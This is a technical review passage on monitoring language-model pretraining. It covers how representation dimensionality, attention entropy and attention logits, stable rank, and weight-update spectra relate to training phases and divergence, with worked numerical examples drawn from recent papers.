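POLCA also can't monitor a run live in its present form, because it uses the whole run to decide which directions and tokens to keep. It needs frequent checkpoints too, one every 20 steps in the arithmetic experiment. Saving K2's 70 billion parameters that often, at two bytes each, would take nearly 9 petabytes over 1.25 million steps.

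## Does the dimensionality of hidden representations mark stages of training?

Even a finely split loss measures only the model's output. Models with nearly equal losses can differ widely in how many directions their hidden vectors spread over. Several measures of this spread are in use, and they do not always agree.

### Five measures of spread

Anisotropy is the tendency of hidden vectors to point in similar directions. Its usual measure is the average cosine similarity, which for n vectors h is

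A = Σ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) / (n(n − 1)), summed over all i ≠ j

A is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and near 0 if their directions are random.

The other measures are computed from the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the vectors' covariance matrix. The i-th eigenvector's share of the total variance is pᵢ = λᵢ/Σⱼλⱼ.

- Participation ratio = 1/Σpᵢ²
- Effective rank, or RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)
- Stable rank = 1/p₁
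- Decay rate α = the exponent in λᵢ ∝ i^(−α), from a line fitted to ln λ against ln i

The first three equal d when d directions share the variance evenly, and 1 when a single direction has all of it. A higher α means that the variances fall off faster. (Stable rank is the quantity already defined for weight matrices, because these eigenvalues are proportional to squared singular values.)

Suppose the four variances of a tiny model change from 8, 6, 1 and 1 to 10, 2, 2 and 2 between two checkpoints.

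| Measure | 8, 6, 1, 1 | 10, 2, 2, 2 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2.51 | 2.29 | More concentrated |
| Stable rank | 2.00 | 1.60 | More concentrated |
| RankMe | 2.89 | 2.93 | More spread out |
| Decay rate α | 1.69 | 1.18 | More spread out |

The participation ratio squares the shares, so large variances dominate it, and stable rank depends only on the largest share. RankMe and α respond more to small shares. Two different formulas can also have the same name. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) applies the entropy formula to singular values instead of their squares, which would change the 2.89 to 3.59.

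### Sample size, centring and one large dimension

An engineer has to estimate the covariance matrix from a sample of tokens, and a small sample makes the vectors seem to occupy fewer directions than they do. For n independent, roughly Gaussian vectors,

1/PR(estimated) ≈ 1/PR(true) + 1/n

where PR is the participation ratio. A true value of 4,000 comes out near 3,160 with 15,000 vectors and near 800 with 1,000, so shrinking the sample would look like a collapse. A true value of 50 barely moves. As with domain losses, a sample drawn from few documents behaves like a smaller one.

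The measured dimensionality also depends on which tokens are sampled. In a standard GPT-2 model, Jha and Reagen found that tokens late in a sequence had roughly twice the participation ratio of early ones, measured inside the feed-forward layers after the activation function. A change in the mix of positions could therefore change the dimensionality measured in the residual stream even if the model stayed the same.

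Centring means subtracting the average vector before computing cosines. If every hidden vector is a shared offset m plus a random deviation, and v is the average squared length of the deviations, the average cosine is about ‖m‖²/(‖m‖² + v). An offset three times as long as a typical deviation gives 0.9, and centring reduces this to about 0. The covariance matrix is centred by definition, so its spectrum may be perfectly even when the uncentred average cosine is high. Conversely, if half the vectors point in one direction and half in the opposite direction, the average cosine is near 0, but the effective rank is 1.

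A single large dimension can dominate all of these measures. If 999 of 1,000 dimensions have a variance of 1 and the other has a variance of 2,500, the participation ratio is 2.0, the stable rank 1.4 and RankMe 13, although 999 directions are equally active. If the large dimension instead had the same value for every token, centring would remove it from the spectrum, but it would still inflate the uncentred cosine.

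### Three phases in OLMo 2 and Pythia

The main evidence that these measures mark stages of training comes from Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (NeurIPS 2025). They used public checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. At each checkpoint, they ran the model on 15,000 sequences of web text, each at most 512 tokens long, and computed RankMe and α from the last layer's vectors for the final token of each sequence.

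The loss fell almost steadily, but the spectrum changed direction twice:

1. During the learning-rate warm-up, the vectors quickly collapsed onto a few dominant directions.
2. RankMe then grew two- to threefold and α fell. Li and colleagues call this the entropy-seeking phase.
3. In the compression-seeking phase, RankMe fell again and α rose, as variance concentrated in the leading directions.

Intermediate layers followed the same sequence. The representations of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model expanded and compressed again later in its run of about 4 trillion tokens, so one cannot tell from a falling RankMe alone how far training has progressed.

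Li and colleagues compared five Pythia models with a table of word-sequence counts from the training data to find out what the phases coincide with. For each token, they found the longest preceding sequence that occurs in the data and used what followed it there to make a prediction. Nearly three quarters of these sequences had four tokens or fewer. On answers to trivia questions, the rank correlation between the table's probabilities and the model's rose during the expansion and peaked near its end. It then levelled off or fell slightly, while the models' predictions kept improving in other ways. This fits the shift from single words to longer sequences that other researchers found in models' predictions.

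Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved through both the expansion and the compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, stayed low and then rose abruptly, mostly during the compression. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to long-range dependencies, which they think the models learn during the compression. This explanation is less well established than the timing, because the two tests also differ in format and in the facts they require, and exact-answer accuracy can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

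### How far Li and colleagues tested causation

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a toy model, a linear network trained by gradient descent to sort inputs into classes. The network separates the common classes first, which raises the effective rank (RankMe). When the rare classes begin to separate, the network has too few dimensions to give each class its own direction, so it reuses existing ones. Each singular value grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so the largest one grows the most and the effective rank falls.

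The geometric phases appeared in the toy model only when some classes were more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes. When either condition was missing, the rank rose and levelled off. Language models usually meet both conditions, with words as the classes. The toy model has no text to memorize and no long-range dependencies to learn, so the phases can appear without the change in abilities that Li and colleagues associate with them.

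Li and colleagues also removed directions from the hidden vectors of trained models. Keeping only the top 10 directions cut SciQ accuracy from 84% to 23% in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 97% to 16% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Removing the top directions instead had little effect, so useful information was spread across the spectrum even after variance had concentrated at the top. This experiment tests which directions a model uses at one checkpoint, but not whether compression causes the gains on TriviaQA. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

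The learning rate is another possible cause, since it was rising during the collapse and fell over much of the rest of each run. The public checkpoints also did not include several seeds of each model, so the error bars reflect variation between text samples, not between training runs.

A later experiment supports the broad pattern. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They repeated the run three times, each time first training the model on symbolic data (logical derivations, bracket sequences or simple algorithms). RankMe rose and then fell in all four runs, though the timing and size of the changes varied between layers.

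The run that started with logical derivations had the lowest RankMe during compression and the best final accuracy on 17 simple language tasks, at 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the ordinary run. The run that started with bracket sequences had the same perplexity as the logic run, 11.07, but a higher RankMe during compression and an accuracy of only 80.3%. With one full run per condition, the link between low rank and better skills could be specific to this kind of data.

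### NerVE's measurements during training

NerVE logs feed-forward spectra during training and compares them just before and just after each layer's activation function, a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. Jha and Reagen used it on language models with 71 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

Before the activation function, a few directions held most of the variance. After it, the variance was spread more evenly, with a higher participation ratio and spectral entropy (the logarithm of RankMe). NerVE also logs how top-heavy the spectrum is and how much the activation function changes its shape.

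Layer-by-layer values can show which part of a model is doing little. In a GPT-2 model without normalization, the GELU activation function left the spectrum of the first six layers almost unchanged and very top-heavy. The model's perplexity was 3.22, compared with 2.71 with normalization. With ReLU, another activation function, the participation ratio in the first two layers was 20 to 300 times higher after the function than before it, and perplexity was 2.99. The loss alone would have been enough to rank the three models, but not to identify the early layers.

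Jha and Reagen also propose using the spectra as a running measure of progress. Across checkpoints of models with eight feed-forward widths, the participation ratio and entropy before the activation function correlated with validation loss at 0.97 or higher in absolute value. The entropy's correlation remained about that high when they sampled only 5% of the tokens. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because loss and dimensionality both change quickly at first and slowly later, and almost any quantity with that shape would correlate strongly with the loss. It would be more useful to test whether the spectrum predicts departures from the smooth loss curve.

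Comparisons between finished models provide weaker support. Wider feed-forward layers can have a higher participation ratio just because they have more dimensions, and wider models also tend to have lower loss. When Jha and Reagen changed the normalization of the feed-forward weights rather than the width, a version with a participation ratio over 600 had a perplexity of 3.12, while one with a ratio of about 200 had a lower perplexity of 3.00. The latter's spectrum stayed less top-heavy throughout training, so they recommend reading the measures together.

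The optimizer also affects dimensionality. A 350-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 33.2 with AdamW and 25.7 with Muon, an optimizer that makes the singular values of each update nearly equal. Muon also produced the highest participation ratio in the middle layers. An alarm threshold chosen for AdamW could therefore be wrong for Muon.

In one NerVE run, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that mixed two placements of normalization broke down after 7,000 steps. It ended with a perplexity of 1,457, compared with 21 for a model that used one placement throughout. The spectra of the two models also diverged, but Jha and Reagen compare whole runs and do not report how long before the breakdown, if at all, this happened.

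In NerVE, better models usually have higher dimensionality, but Cheng and colleagues' most skilled model had the lowest, so neither a rise nor a fall is a sign of improvement in general. NerVE measured feed-forward activations, while Cheng and colleagues measured the layers' hidden states. NerVE's main GPT-2 runs also used only 2.1 billion tokens and may have stopped before any compression.

### Stable rank before a gradient explosion

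Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MSign*, studied falling rank in weight matrices as a precursor of failure. In a 24-layer model with 5 million parameters, the stable rank of the early layers' weights dropped sharply around step 20,000. Training collapsed near step 30,000, about 10,000 steps (1.2 billion tokens) later. The drop had a smaller lead over the gradient norm, which began to grow explosively at around the same time.

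Their explanation starts from a matrix's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value and the most it can stretch a vector:

‖W‖₂ = ‖W‖_F / √(stable rank)

If the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F stays fixed and the stable rank falls from 16 to 4, the spectral norm doubles. Stretching in one layer does little damage if the next layer shrinks the stretched direction. Ren and colleagues therefore also tracked alignment, the cosine between the output direction along which one layer stretches most and the input direction that the next layer stretches most. Alignment increased before the failure.

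If each of L layers can stretch a small change in its input by at least M, and the alignment between neighbours is at least a, the whole stack can stretch it by at least

(aM)^L / a

For 24 layers and M = 1.5, increasing a from 0.6 to 0.8 raises this bound from 0.13 to 99. The backward pass multiplies by the same layers, so gradients can explode too. Ren and colleagues present this as one sufficient cause of failure and do not claim that it explains every failure.

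They tested the explanation by restoring the stable rank. Every 100 steps, their optimizer, MSign, sets all of a matrix's nonzero singular values equal and rescales the result to its old Frobenius norm. This maximizes the stable rank without changing the singular vectors. All four models failed without this step and trained stably with it.

| Model | Approximate step of failure without MSign |
|---|---|
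| 5 million parameters | 30,000 |
| 40 million parameters | 50,000 |
| 1 billion parameters | 2,000 |
| 3 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 3,000 |

In the two smaller models, treating only the attention matrices prevented failure, but treating only the feed-forward matrices did not. Treatment intervals from 10 to 10,000 steps worked, though the 5-million-parameter model had occasional spikes at 10,000. An interval of 100,000 steps failed because both models collapse before the first treatment.

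This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the spectrum changed the outcome. But at a fixed Frobenius norm, raising the stable rank is the same as lowering the spectral norm, so the experiment can't show whether the number of active directions matters or only the largest singular value. Changing the attention matrices may also have worked by limiting attention logits, which depend on the sizes of the query and key matrices.

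The intervention also does not establish how reliable an alarm would be. In all four of Cheng and colleagues' runs, the stable rank of the attention weights dropped sharply early in language training and then levelled off, yet none of the runs failed. A monitor would have to distinguish this ordinary decline from a dangerous one. That could be especially hard when a model fails early, as the 1-billion-parameter one did after only 2,000 steps. A second sharp drop after a long plateau would be more suspicious, but nobody has measured how often healthy runs have one.

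### Does anisotropy come from attention or word frequency?

An older explanation for anisotropy blames rare words. The model has one output vector wᵢ for each vocabulary entry, and each prediction changes it by

γ(yᵢ − pᵢ)h

under plain gradient descent, where γ is the learning rate, h the final hidden vector and pᵢ the probability given to the token. The number yᵢ is 1 if the token is correct and 0 otherwise. For a rare token, yᵢ is almost always 0, so nearly every update pushes its vector away from h. If the hidden vectors share an average direction, all the rare tokens drift the opposite way together and end up pointing in similar directions.

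Rare tokens can't be the whole explanation for anisotropy. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found anisotropic hidden states in language models whose training objectives should not suffer directly from rare tokens, and in transformers trained on other kinds of data. An earlier version, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), includes language models that build words from characters. It also examines untrained layers and suggests that producing sharply concentrated attention weights distorts the hidden vectors. Because this analysis leaves out training, it can't establish how much of a trained model's anisotropy arises this way.

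Calling anisotropy "inherent" may also be too strong. In Kulkarni and colleagues' small transformers, the final-layer vectors had low cosine similarity even when the output vectors were closely aligned. They cite earlier researchers who reported the same for final-layer vectors, and others who attribute anisotropy to AdamW's running average of squared gradients or to a few "rogue" dimensions. These causes can operate together, and cosine similarity alone does not distinguish them.

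The sources also disagree about whether anisotropy is harmful. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reviews work showing that some earlier conclusions relied on fragile measures and that spreading vectors perfectly evenly across directions can be incompatible with well-separated clusters. On this view, concentrating variance in fewer directions may help a model generalize, which would fit Cheng and colleagues' result.

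### Is low rank a sign of saturation in small models?

The performance of some small models drops late in pretraining and then plateaus, which researchers call saturation. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, attribute this to the softmax bottleneck. A model computes its logits by multiplying hidden vectors by an output matrix, so the matrix of logits across many contexts can't have a rank higher than the hidden width. If the true next-word probabilities require a higher rank, the model can't match them exactly. They found that models with hidden widths below about 1,000 tend to develop degenerate representations and worse evaluation results late in training.

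Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether low rank is responsible. They trained 108 models based on the open OLMo design, most with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, on 8 to 128 billion tokens. One 14-million-parameter model matched the smallest Pythia model, except that its attention and feed-forward parts ran in sequence instead of in parallel. The Pythia model's loss rose near the end of training as the effective rank of its output matrix dropped abruptly. The new model showed neither change, despite having the same hidden width and therefore the same bottleneck.

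They then trained the 14-million-parameter model with a smaller batch and only 8 billion tokens. Its effective rank gradually fell much lower, but its loss did not get worse, so low rank alone does not cause saturation. An abrupt drop may still be informative, since one accompanied the damage in Pythia, but that is only one case. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect the parallel layout and note that Pythia's output matrix had a much larger spectral norm.

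Across the 108 models, effective rank often followed the training settings more closely than performance. Larger batches and stronger weight decay raised it, while the loss was lowest at an intermediate batch size. Stopping the learning-rate decay at 10% of the peak, rather than 1% or zero, gave a slightly higher rank and a worse loss. Among 28-million-parameter models with losses near 5, the effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of its maximum. The rank might therefore rise partway through a run just because an engineer increased the batch size. The rank of the final hidden vectors varied much less and did not reliably follow that of the output matrix, so one can't be used as a substitute for the other.

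Some 4-million-parameter models trained with weak weight decay had a good loss despite an extremely low effective rank. Their loss became much worse after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. In this case, low rank was a sign of a weakness that wasn't visible in the ordinary loss.

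## Do attention entropy and attention logits warn of trouble?

Ren and colleagues' MSign may have worked by limiting the attention logits, which engineers can also track directly. The logit for a query q and a key k, each a vector of d numbers, is

z = q·k/√d

The logits for one query form a row. The entropy H of the row's attention weights is 0 when one position has all the weight and ln n when n positions share it equally.

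### How large logits starve the gradient

Suppose a head gives three positions the logits 2, 1 and 0, and training then multiplies all three by the same factor.

| Factor | Logits | Attention weights | Entropy | Slope of the top weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 6, 3, 0 | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 | 0.21 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995, 0.00005, 0.000000002 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |

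The slope a(1 − a), where a is the top weight, measures how fast that weight changes with its own logit. The gradient reaches the queries and keys only through such slopes, and the last slope is about 5,000 times smaller than the first. The head's value vectors can still learn, but almost no gradient remains to correct which position the head attends to.

Fairly small logits are enough for this. If one of N keys is to receive at least 1 − ε of the weight, *Learning Less Is More* (2026) shows that the highest and lowest logits in the row must differ by at least

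ln[(N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε]

For one key among 8,192 to receive 99% of the attention weight, its logit must exceed the others by about 13.6, assuming the others are equal. But a large maximum logit does not prove that attention is concentrated, because adding 1,000 to every logit in a row leaves the weights unchanged. The maximum logit can therefore be large even when attention entropy is high.

### Entropy collapse and the temperature experiment

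In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023), Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues at Apple called pathologically low attention entropy "entropy collapse". When they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned image classifier, attention entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged. They also saw low entropy and divergence occur together in translation and speech models.

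They also proved how low the entropy can go. If the logits in a row of T positions have a norm of at most σ, then

H ≥ ln(1 + (T − 1)β) + σβ√(T(T − 1))/(1 + (T − 1)β), with β = exp(−σ√(T/(T − 1)))

For 1,024 positions, the maximum entropy is 6.9. The lower bound is 6.4 at σ = 5, 0.49 at σ = 10 and 0.00004 at σ = 20. Modest growth in the logits can therefore allow the entropy to collapse suddenly, although the bound does not imply that it will.

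To test whether low attention entropy causes instability, Zhai and colleagues abruptly lowered the temperature that divides all the attention logits in an image classifier from 1 to 0.1, which multiplied every logit by ten. At epoch 10, during the learning-rate warm-up, this change sent the first layer's entropy close to zero and made training unstable. At epoch 50, the entropy fell less, and the model recovered but ended with lower accuracy. For changes at epoch 10, temperatures below 0.15 caused instability, while those between 0.16 and 1 did not. Raising the temperature to 100 hurt performance without making training unstable, so the suddenness of the change can't fully explain the instability.

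The unstable runs also crossed a known limit on sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss. AdamW's steps tend to overshoot when sharpness exceeds about 38 divided by the learning rate. Lowering the temperature changes both curvature and entropy, so it is hard to tell which one caused the instability.

The tiny slopes in the table are compatible with the high gradient norms that Zhai and colleagues associate with collapse, because a saturated softmax is flat only away from ties. If the gap between two logits is c·x, where x is some feature of the text, the attention weight a changes with x at a rate of c·a(1 − a), which peaks at c/4 when the logits are equal. Multiplying the logits by ten therefore makes the head unresponsive to most inputs but ten times as sensitive at a tie.

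### Preventing the collapse

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix W with

Ŵ = g·W/‖W‖₂

where ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value and g is a learned number that starts at 1. The matrix can still become as large as before, but only through g, which changes smoothly. They tested it on translation models with equal numbers of encoder and decoder layers, and trained each version with three seeds. The table gives the number of failed runs.

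| Layers in each half | Post-LN | Post-LN with σReparam | DeepNorm | DeepNorm with σReparam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 18 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 50 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 100 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Post-LN normalizes after each residual addition, and DeepNorm also rescales the residual connections. The 18-layer case is the most informative because attention entropy collapsed in the failed run but gradients did not vanish. The deeper post-LN models had both problems.

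σReparam constrains every linear layer, so its success does not show that low attention entropy causes instability. Zhai and colleagues call the causal relationship between the two unclear. The image classifier's attention entropy also fell steadily throughout healthy training with σReparam, so a decline alone is not a sign of trouble.

### Predicting divergence from smaller models

Dehghani and colleagues (2023) saw attention logits grow in an image model with 22 billion parameters. In *Small-Scale Proxies for Large-Scale Transformer Training Instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) reproduced this growth in small language models by raising the learning rate. They trained GPT-2-like models on web text, normally for 100,000 steps, with peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3.

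Attention logits are especially sensitive to weight size because they are products of two learned projections. Doubling both the query and key matrices quadruples the logits, while doubling the weights of an ordinary layer only doubles its output. Wortsman and colleagues found that the logits grew because the queries and keys became larger, not because they became more closely aligned. The logits also grew when the softmax was replaced with a function applied to each logit separately, so softmax saturation does not start the growth.

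They then tried to predict a failure. For each learning rate, they recorded the largest logit in the first layer at step 2,000 and fitted a quadratic curve against model size. Every run with a value above 10,000 had diverged. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve predicted a value above 10,000 for a model with 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that model, and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value.

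The prediction came before the run, so it is better evidence than a threshold chosen after the failure. But it was one prediction, for a model trained with the same recipe as the smaller ones. The measurement also had to come from near step 2,000, because much earlier values were uninformative and by much later the unstable runs had already diverged.

The threshold doesn't carry over to other recipes. In the 540-million-parameter models of *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, divergence at high learning rates was associated with maximum attention logits of about 4,000. Runs that diverged because of noisy data never reached that level, even when the data was noisy enough that every run failed. Among those noisy runs, divergence began to occur at maximum logits of about 1,800. An alarm at 4,000 would have missed these failures, but an engineer who sees a low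 maximum during a divergence could suspect the data instead of the learning rate.

### QK-Norm changes the logits directly

One common version of QK-Norm divides each query and key by the root mean square of its d entries, which gives it length √d. The dot product of two such vectors is at most d in magnitude. Attention divides this product by √d to get the logit, so the logit is at most √d in magnitude, or about 11.3 when d = 128.

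The normalization usually includes learned scales, which can raise this limit. If all the scales for queries and keys grow to 3, the limit rises ninefold, to about 102. Even without larger scales, QK-Norm still allows sharply focused attention, because the logits can span 22.6 and one of 8,192 keys can take 99% of the weight if its logit is 13.6 above the others.

In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, QK-Norm allowed a 1.2-billion-parameter model to train at a learning rate of 0.3. Without it, the highest usable learning rate fell as models grew. At lower learning rates, the final losses with and without QK-Norm were indistinguishable, so QK-Norm mattered mainly where the logits had been growing. This is good evidence that uncontrolled query and key sizes cause this kind of divergence. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run also stopped spiking after a switch to QK-Norm, though the engineers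 changed other things at the same time.

Stable attention logits are less reassuring when the architecture limits how large they can get. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found no logit explosion at its model size, but its models already used normalization inside attention. For a model with QK-Norm, an engineer would learn more by also logging its learned scales.

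### QK-Clip in Kimi K2

Moonshot AI used the largest attention logit as a control signal in Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters (unrelated to the K2 models discussed earlier). Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Kimi K2* that they pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. They used the Muon optimizer, which in their experiments produced exploding logits more often than AdamW. In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, the largest logit soon passed 1,000.

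They could not use QK-Norm because Kimi K2's attention compresses the keys and never fully reconstructs them when the finished model runs. Their alternative, QK-Clip, acts on the weights after an optimizer step. For each head with a largest logit S above a threshold τ, it computes

γ = τ/S

and, in ordinary attention, multiplies the head's query and key matrices by √γ each. If S is 400 and τ is 100, then γ is 0.25, both matrices halve, and every logit in the head falls to a quarter of its old value. The next update can still push it up again.

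Bai and colleagues set the clipping threshold τ to 100. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), 12.7% of the heads, or about 500 of 3,904, needed clipping at least once during the first 70,000 steps, and none did afterward. The largest logit in the model stayed at 100 for about the first 30% of training, then declined without any change to τ.

The absence of spikes is consistent with logit growth being a cause of instability, but Moonshot did not train a second trillion-parameter model without clipping. It directly compared only two models with 3 billion parameters, and clipping at a stricter threshold of 30 made almost no difference to their loss. This is evidence that clipping is safe, but it doesn't show whether Kimi K2 needed it.

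*Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) compares the remedies at three learning rates. At 0.0003, all of them performed similarly. At 0.003, QK-Clip did worse than the others, particularly with compressed keys, and at 0.03 it failed to prevent instability. Either QK-Norm or a controlled learning rate for the queries and keys was enough to limit the maximum logit. Capping the largest logit after each update may therefore be too late if the logits change too much in one step.

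Clipping can also cause damage. In preliminary experiments for *Motif 3* (2026), a clipping rule repeatedly shrank a key matrix shared between heads faster than training could restore it, and the key weights drifted towards zero. Kimi K2's rule does not change the shared part of the keys. *Motif 3* kept clipping in its final recipe, checking the logits every 10 steps, with thresholds of 100 for most of pretraining and 200 for training on 256,000-token sequences.

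### When low entropy is healthy

Some heads work by attending to very few positions. An induction head with a perfect prefix-matching score puts all its attention weight on one token in the repeated sequence, so its entropy is zero. A fall in entropy could therefore mean that such a head has formed. Heat maps in *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) show both low- and high-entropy heads in the finished model Qwen3-0.6B. An average over heads would combine the two kinds.

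Many heads also put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head needs somewhere to put them even when no earlier text is useful. If the first token's value vector is small, attending to it adds little to the residual stream. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the result as an implicit gate of size

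1 − a(sink)

where a(sink) is the attention weight on the sink. A head with 95% of its weight there is mostly switched off. If it spreads the other 5% evenly over 1,000 tokens, its entropy is only 0.54, compared with a maximum of 6.9. This may be useful behaviour, though the same work suggests that once such gates form, a few heads can start doing most of the work.

Sinks can also produce very large logits in a working model. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a maximum logit of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a released model. Between 26 and 28 of its heads exceeded Kimi K2's threshold of 100. These were sink heads, and constant terms added to the queries and keys caused their large logits. The maximum stayed within 1% of its original value during further training with AdamW or Muon. An alarm on each head's growth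 would therefore have avoided the constant false alarms that a fixed threshold of 100 would have raised.

Low attention entropy may do harm even when the loss doesn't spike and the logits don't explode. *Learning Less Is More* links worse pretraining to upper layers that specialize before the features they compare have matured. In a GPT-style control run, the upper-layer logit was only about 1.3 early in training. Matched models with gated feed-forward layers had lower logits and higher entropy. Detecting this problem would require tracking entropy by layer from the start of training, because an alarm set for very large logits would not go off.

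Attention entropy also depends on how many positions a token can attend to. The maximum is 2.3 nats for a token that can attend to 10 positions and 9.0 for one that can attend to 8,192. A new mix of document lengths could therefore change the average entropy even if the model stays the same. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, controls for this by measuring entropy over a fixed set of positions. Dividing each token's entropy by its maximum also helps, but does not account for differences in how a head uses long and short texts.

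### What a fused kernel throws away

A fused kernel never stores the full table of attention logits, which would hold 67 million numbers for one head and one sequence of 8,192 tokens. FlashAttention, the usual fused kernel, processes queries and keys in small blocks. For each query, it keeps a running maximum m of the logits z, a running sum ℓ of exp(z − m), and a partial output. When a later block contains a larger logit, FlashAttention rescales the old sum and output to match the new maximum.

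Suppose the first block contains logits 2 and 1. Then m is 2 and ℓ is 1 + e^(−1), or 1.37. If the next block contains 4 and 0, m becomes 4 and ℓ becomes 1.37·e^(−2) + 1 + e^(−4), or 1.20. The kernel can now discard all four logits. It retains only the output and the log-sum-exp,

L = m + ln ℓ

which is 4.19 here. The backward pass recomputes the attention weights one block at a time.

Huang and colleagues argue that getting the largest logit from a production kernel requires either invasive changes or a second computation, and that neither is acceptable in a large run. That seems too strong, because Kimi K2's algorithm uses maxima that the forward pass has already computed, and its run was among the largest with a public report. Still, *Motif 3* notes that recomputing the logits would add a pass at every layer, and the work in each added pass would grow with the square of the sequence length.

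The retained L can also provide an estimate if the software exposes it. For a row of n logits,

L − ln n ≤ m ≤ L

so with 8,192 positions, L is within about 9 of the maximum. That is accurate enough to distinguish 100 from 1,000.

### How rounding errors in FlashAttention build up

Logits can also grow because of a fault in the attention computation. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) investigated a loss explosion that users had been reporting for more than two years. It occurred in a 12-layer GPT-2 model trained with FlashAttention and BF16, a 16-bit number format that stores only 7 bits for the fraction. They replayed the same batches in the same order, so the data could not cause differences between tests.

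The failure persisted when they processed the whole sequence as one block, so dividing it into blocks was not to blame. An unusual rise in the largest singular values led them to the second layer. Using FlashAttention only in that layer reproduced the explosion, and replacing it only there prevented it. They then narrowed the fault to the attention output O, which the backward pass uses to compute one number per token:

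δ = Σ dO·O

where dO is the gradient of the loss with respect to O and the sum runs over the entries of both vectors. Computing O at higher precision restored stability. Doing so for just six of the layer's twelve heads was also enough.

Ordinary rounding errors mostly cancel, but these accumulated. The errors in δ, summed over each of the last steps before the explosion, were consistently positive, and they multiplied weight changes that pointed in similar directions across tokens and steps. Over 10,000 equal steps, a constant error adds up to 10,000 times its one-step size, while independent random errors add up to only about 100 times theirs. The accumulated error enlarged the weights and activations until training failed. Qiu and Yao removed the rounding bias with a small change to FlashAttention, and the model trained stably.

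This series of interventions is unusually strong evidence for a cause. It also shows why a logit alarm may come late, since the updates are already faulty before they make the logits large. QK-Norm or clipping might limit the growth without correcting the arithmetic that causes it.

### Watching recent updates instead of the logits

Huang and colleagues looked for the accumulated error in the weight updates of their 8-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They reduced the precision of the numbers entering FlashAttention's backward pass by deleting fraction bits. The most extreme version deleted all of them, which turns 1.9 into 1 and 3.9 into 2. Milder versions kept one or two.

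Each measurement compared the current weights with a copy from 500 steps earlier. At step 15,000 of the harshest run, the stable rank of these recent updates had fallen to 51% of normal, while the stable rank of the raw weights was still 96% of normal. The size of the updates was 104% of normal, so monitoring their norm would have given little warning. The loss started rising about 4,000 steps later.

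The fault is hard to see in the raw weights because most of their spectrum comes from their random starting values. Suppose a matrix has 100 singular values of 1, and an update adds 0.02 along one of those directions. The matrix's stable rank falls only from 100 to 96, although the update alone has a stable rank of 1. Subtracting an earlier copy of the weights removes the starting values and leaves only the change since that copy.

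Huang and colleagues also measured the change in what the queries and keys compute together. Attention logits depend on the two weight matrices through the product W_q·W_kᵀ, so doubling one matrix and halving the other changes nothing. To first order, the change in the product is

ΔW_q·W_kᵀ + W_q·ΔW_kᵀ

where ΔW is the change in a matrix over the last 500 steps. At step 35,000 of the run that kept one fraction bit, the effective rank of this quantity was 25.8% below normal, compared with 16.6% for the separate updates. In the run that kept two bits, the figures were 9.9% and 3.5%. A shortcut makes the spectrum affordable. By working with a small matrix that has the same nonzero singular values as the full product, they cut the time for a product of width 4,000 from 3.6 seconds to 0.12 seconds on one processor.

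The milder faults also raise a problem for an alarm. With one bit kept, the loss began to rise near step 36,000, only 1,000 steps after the deviation was measured at 25.8%, though the deviation had begun earlier. Huang and colleagues report no such rise for the run with two bits kept, so its deviation of 9.9% might have been a very early warning or a harmless difference.

The faults were deliberate and much cruder than normal BF16 rounding, so the 4,000-step lead may not apply to an accidental fault. Huang and colleagues compared the spectra with loss, gradient norm and benchmark accuracy, but not with attention entropy or the largest logit, so the experiment doesn't show whether update spectra give an earlier warning than those last two signals.

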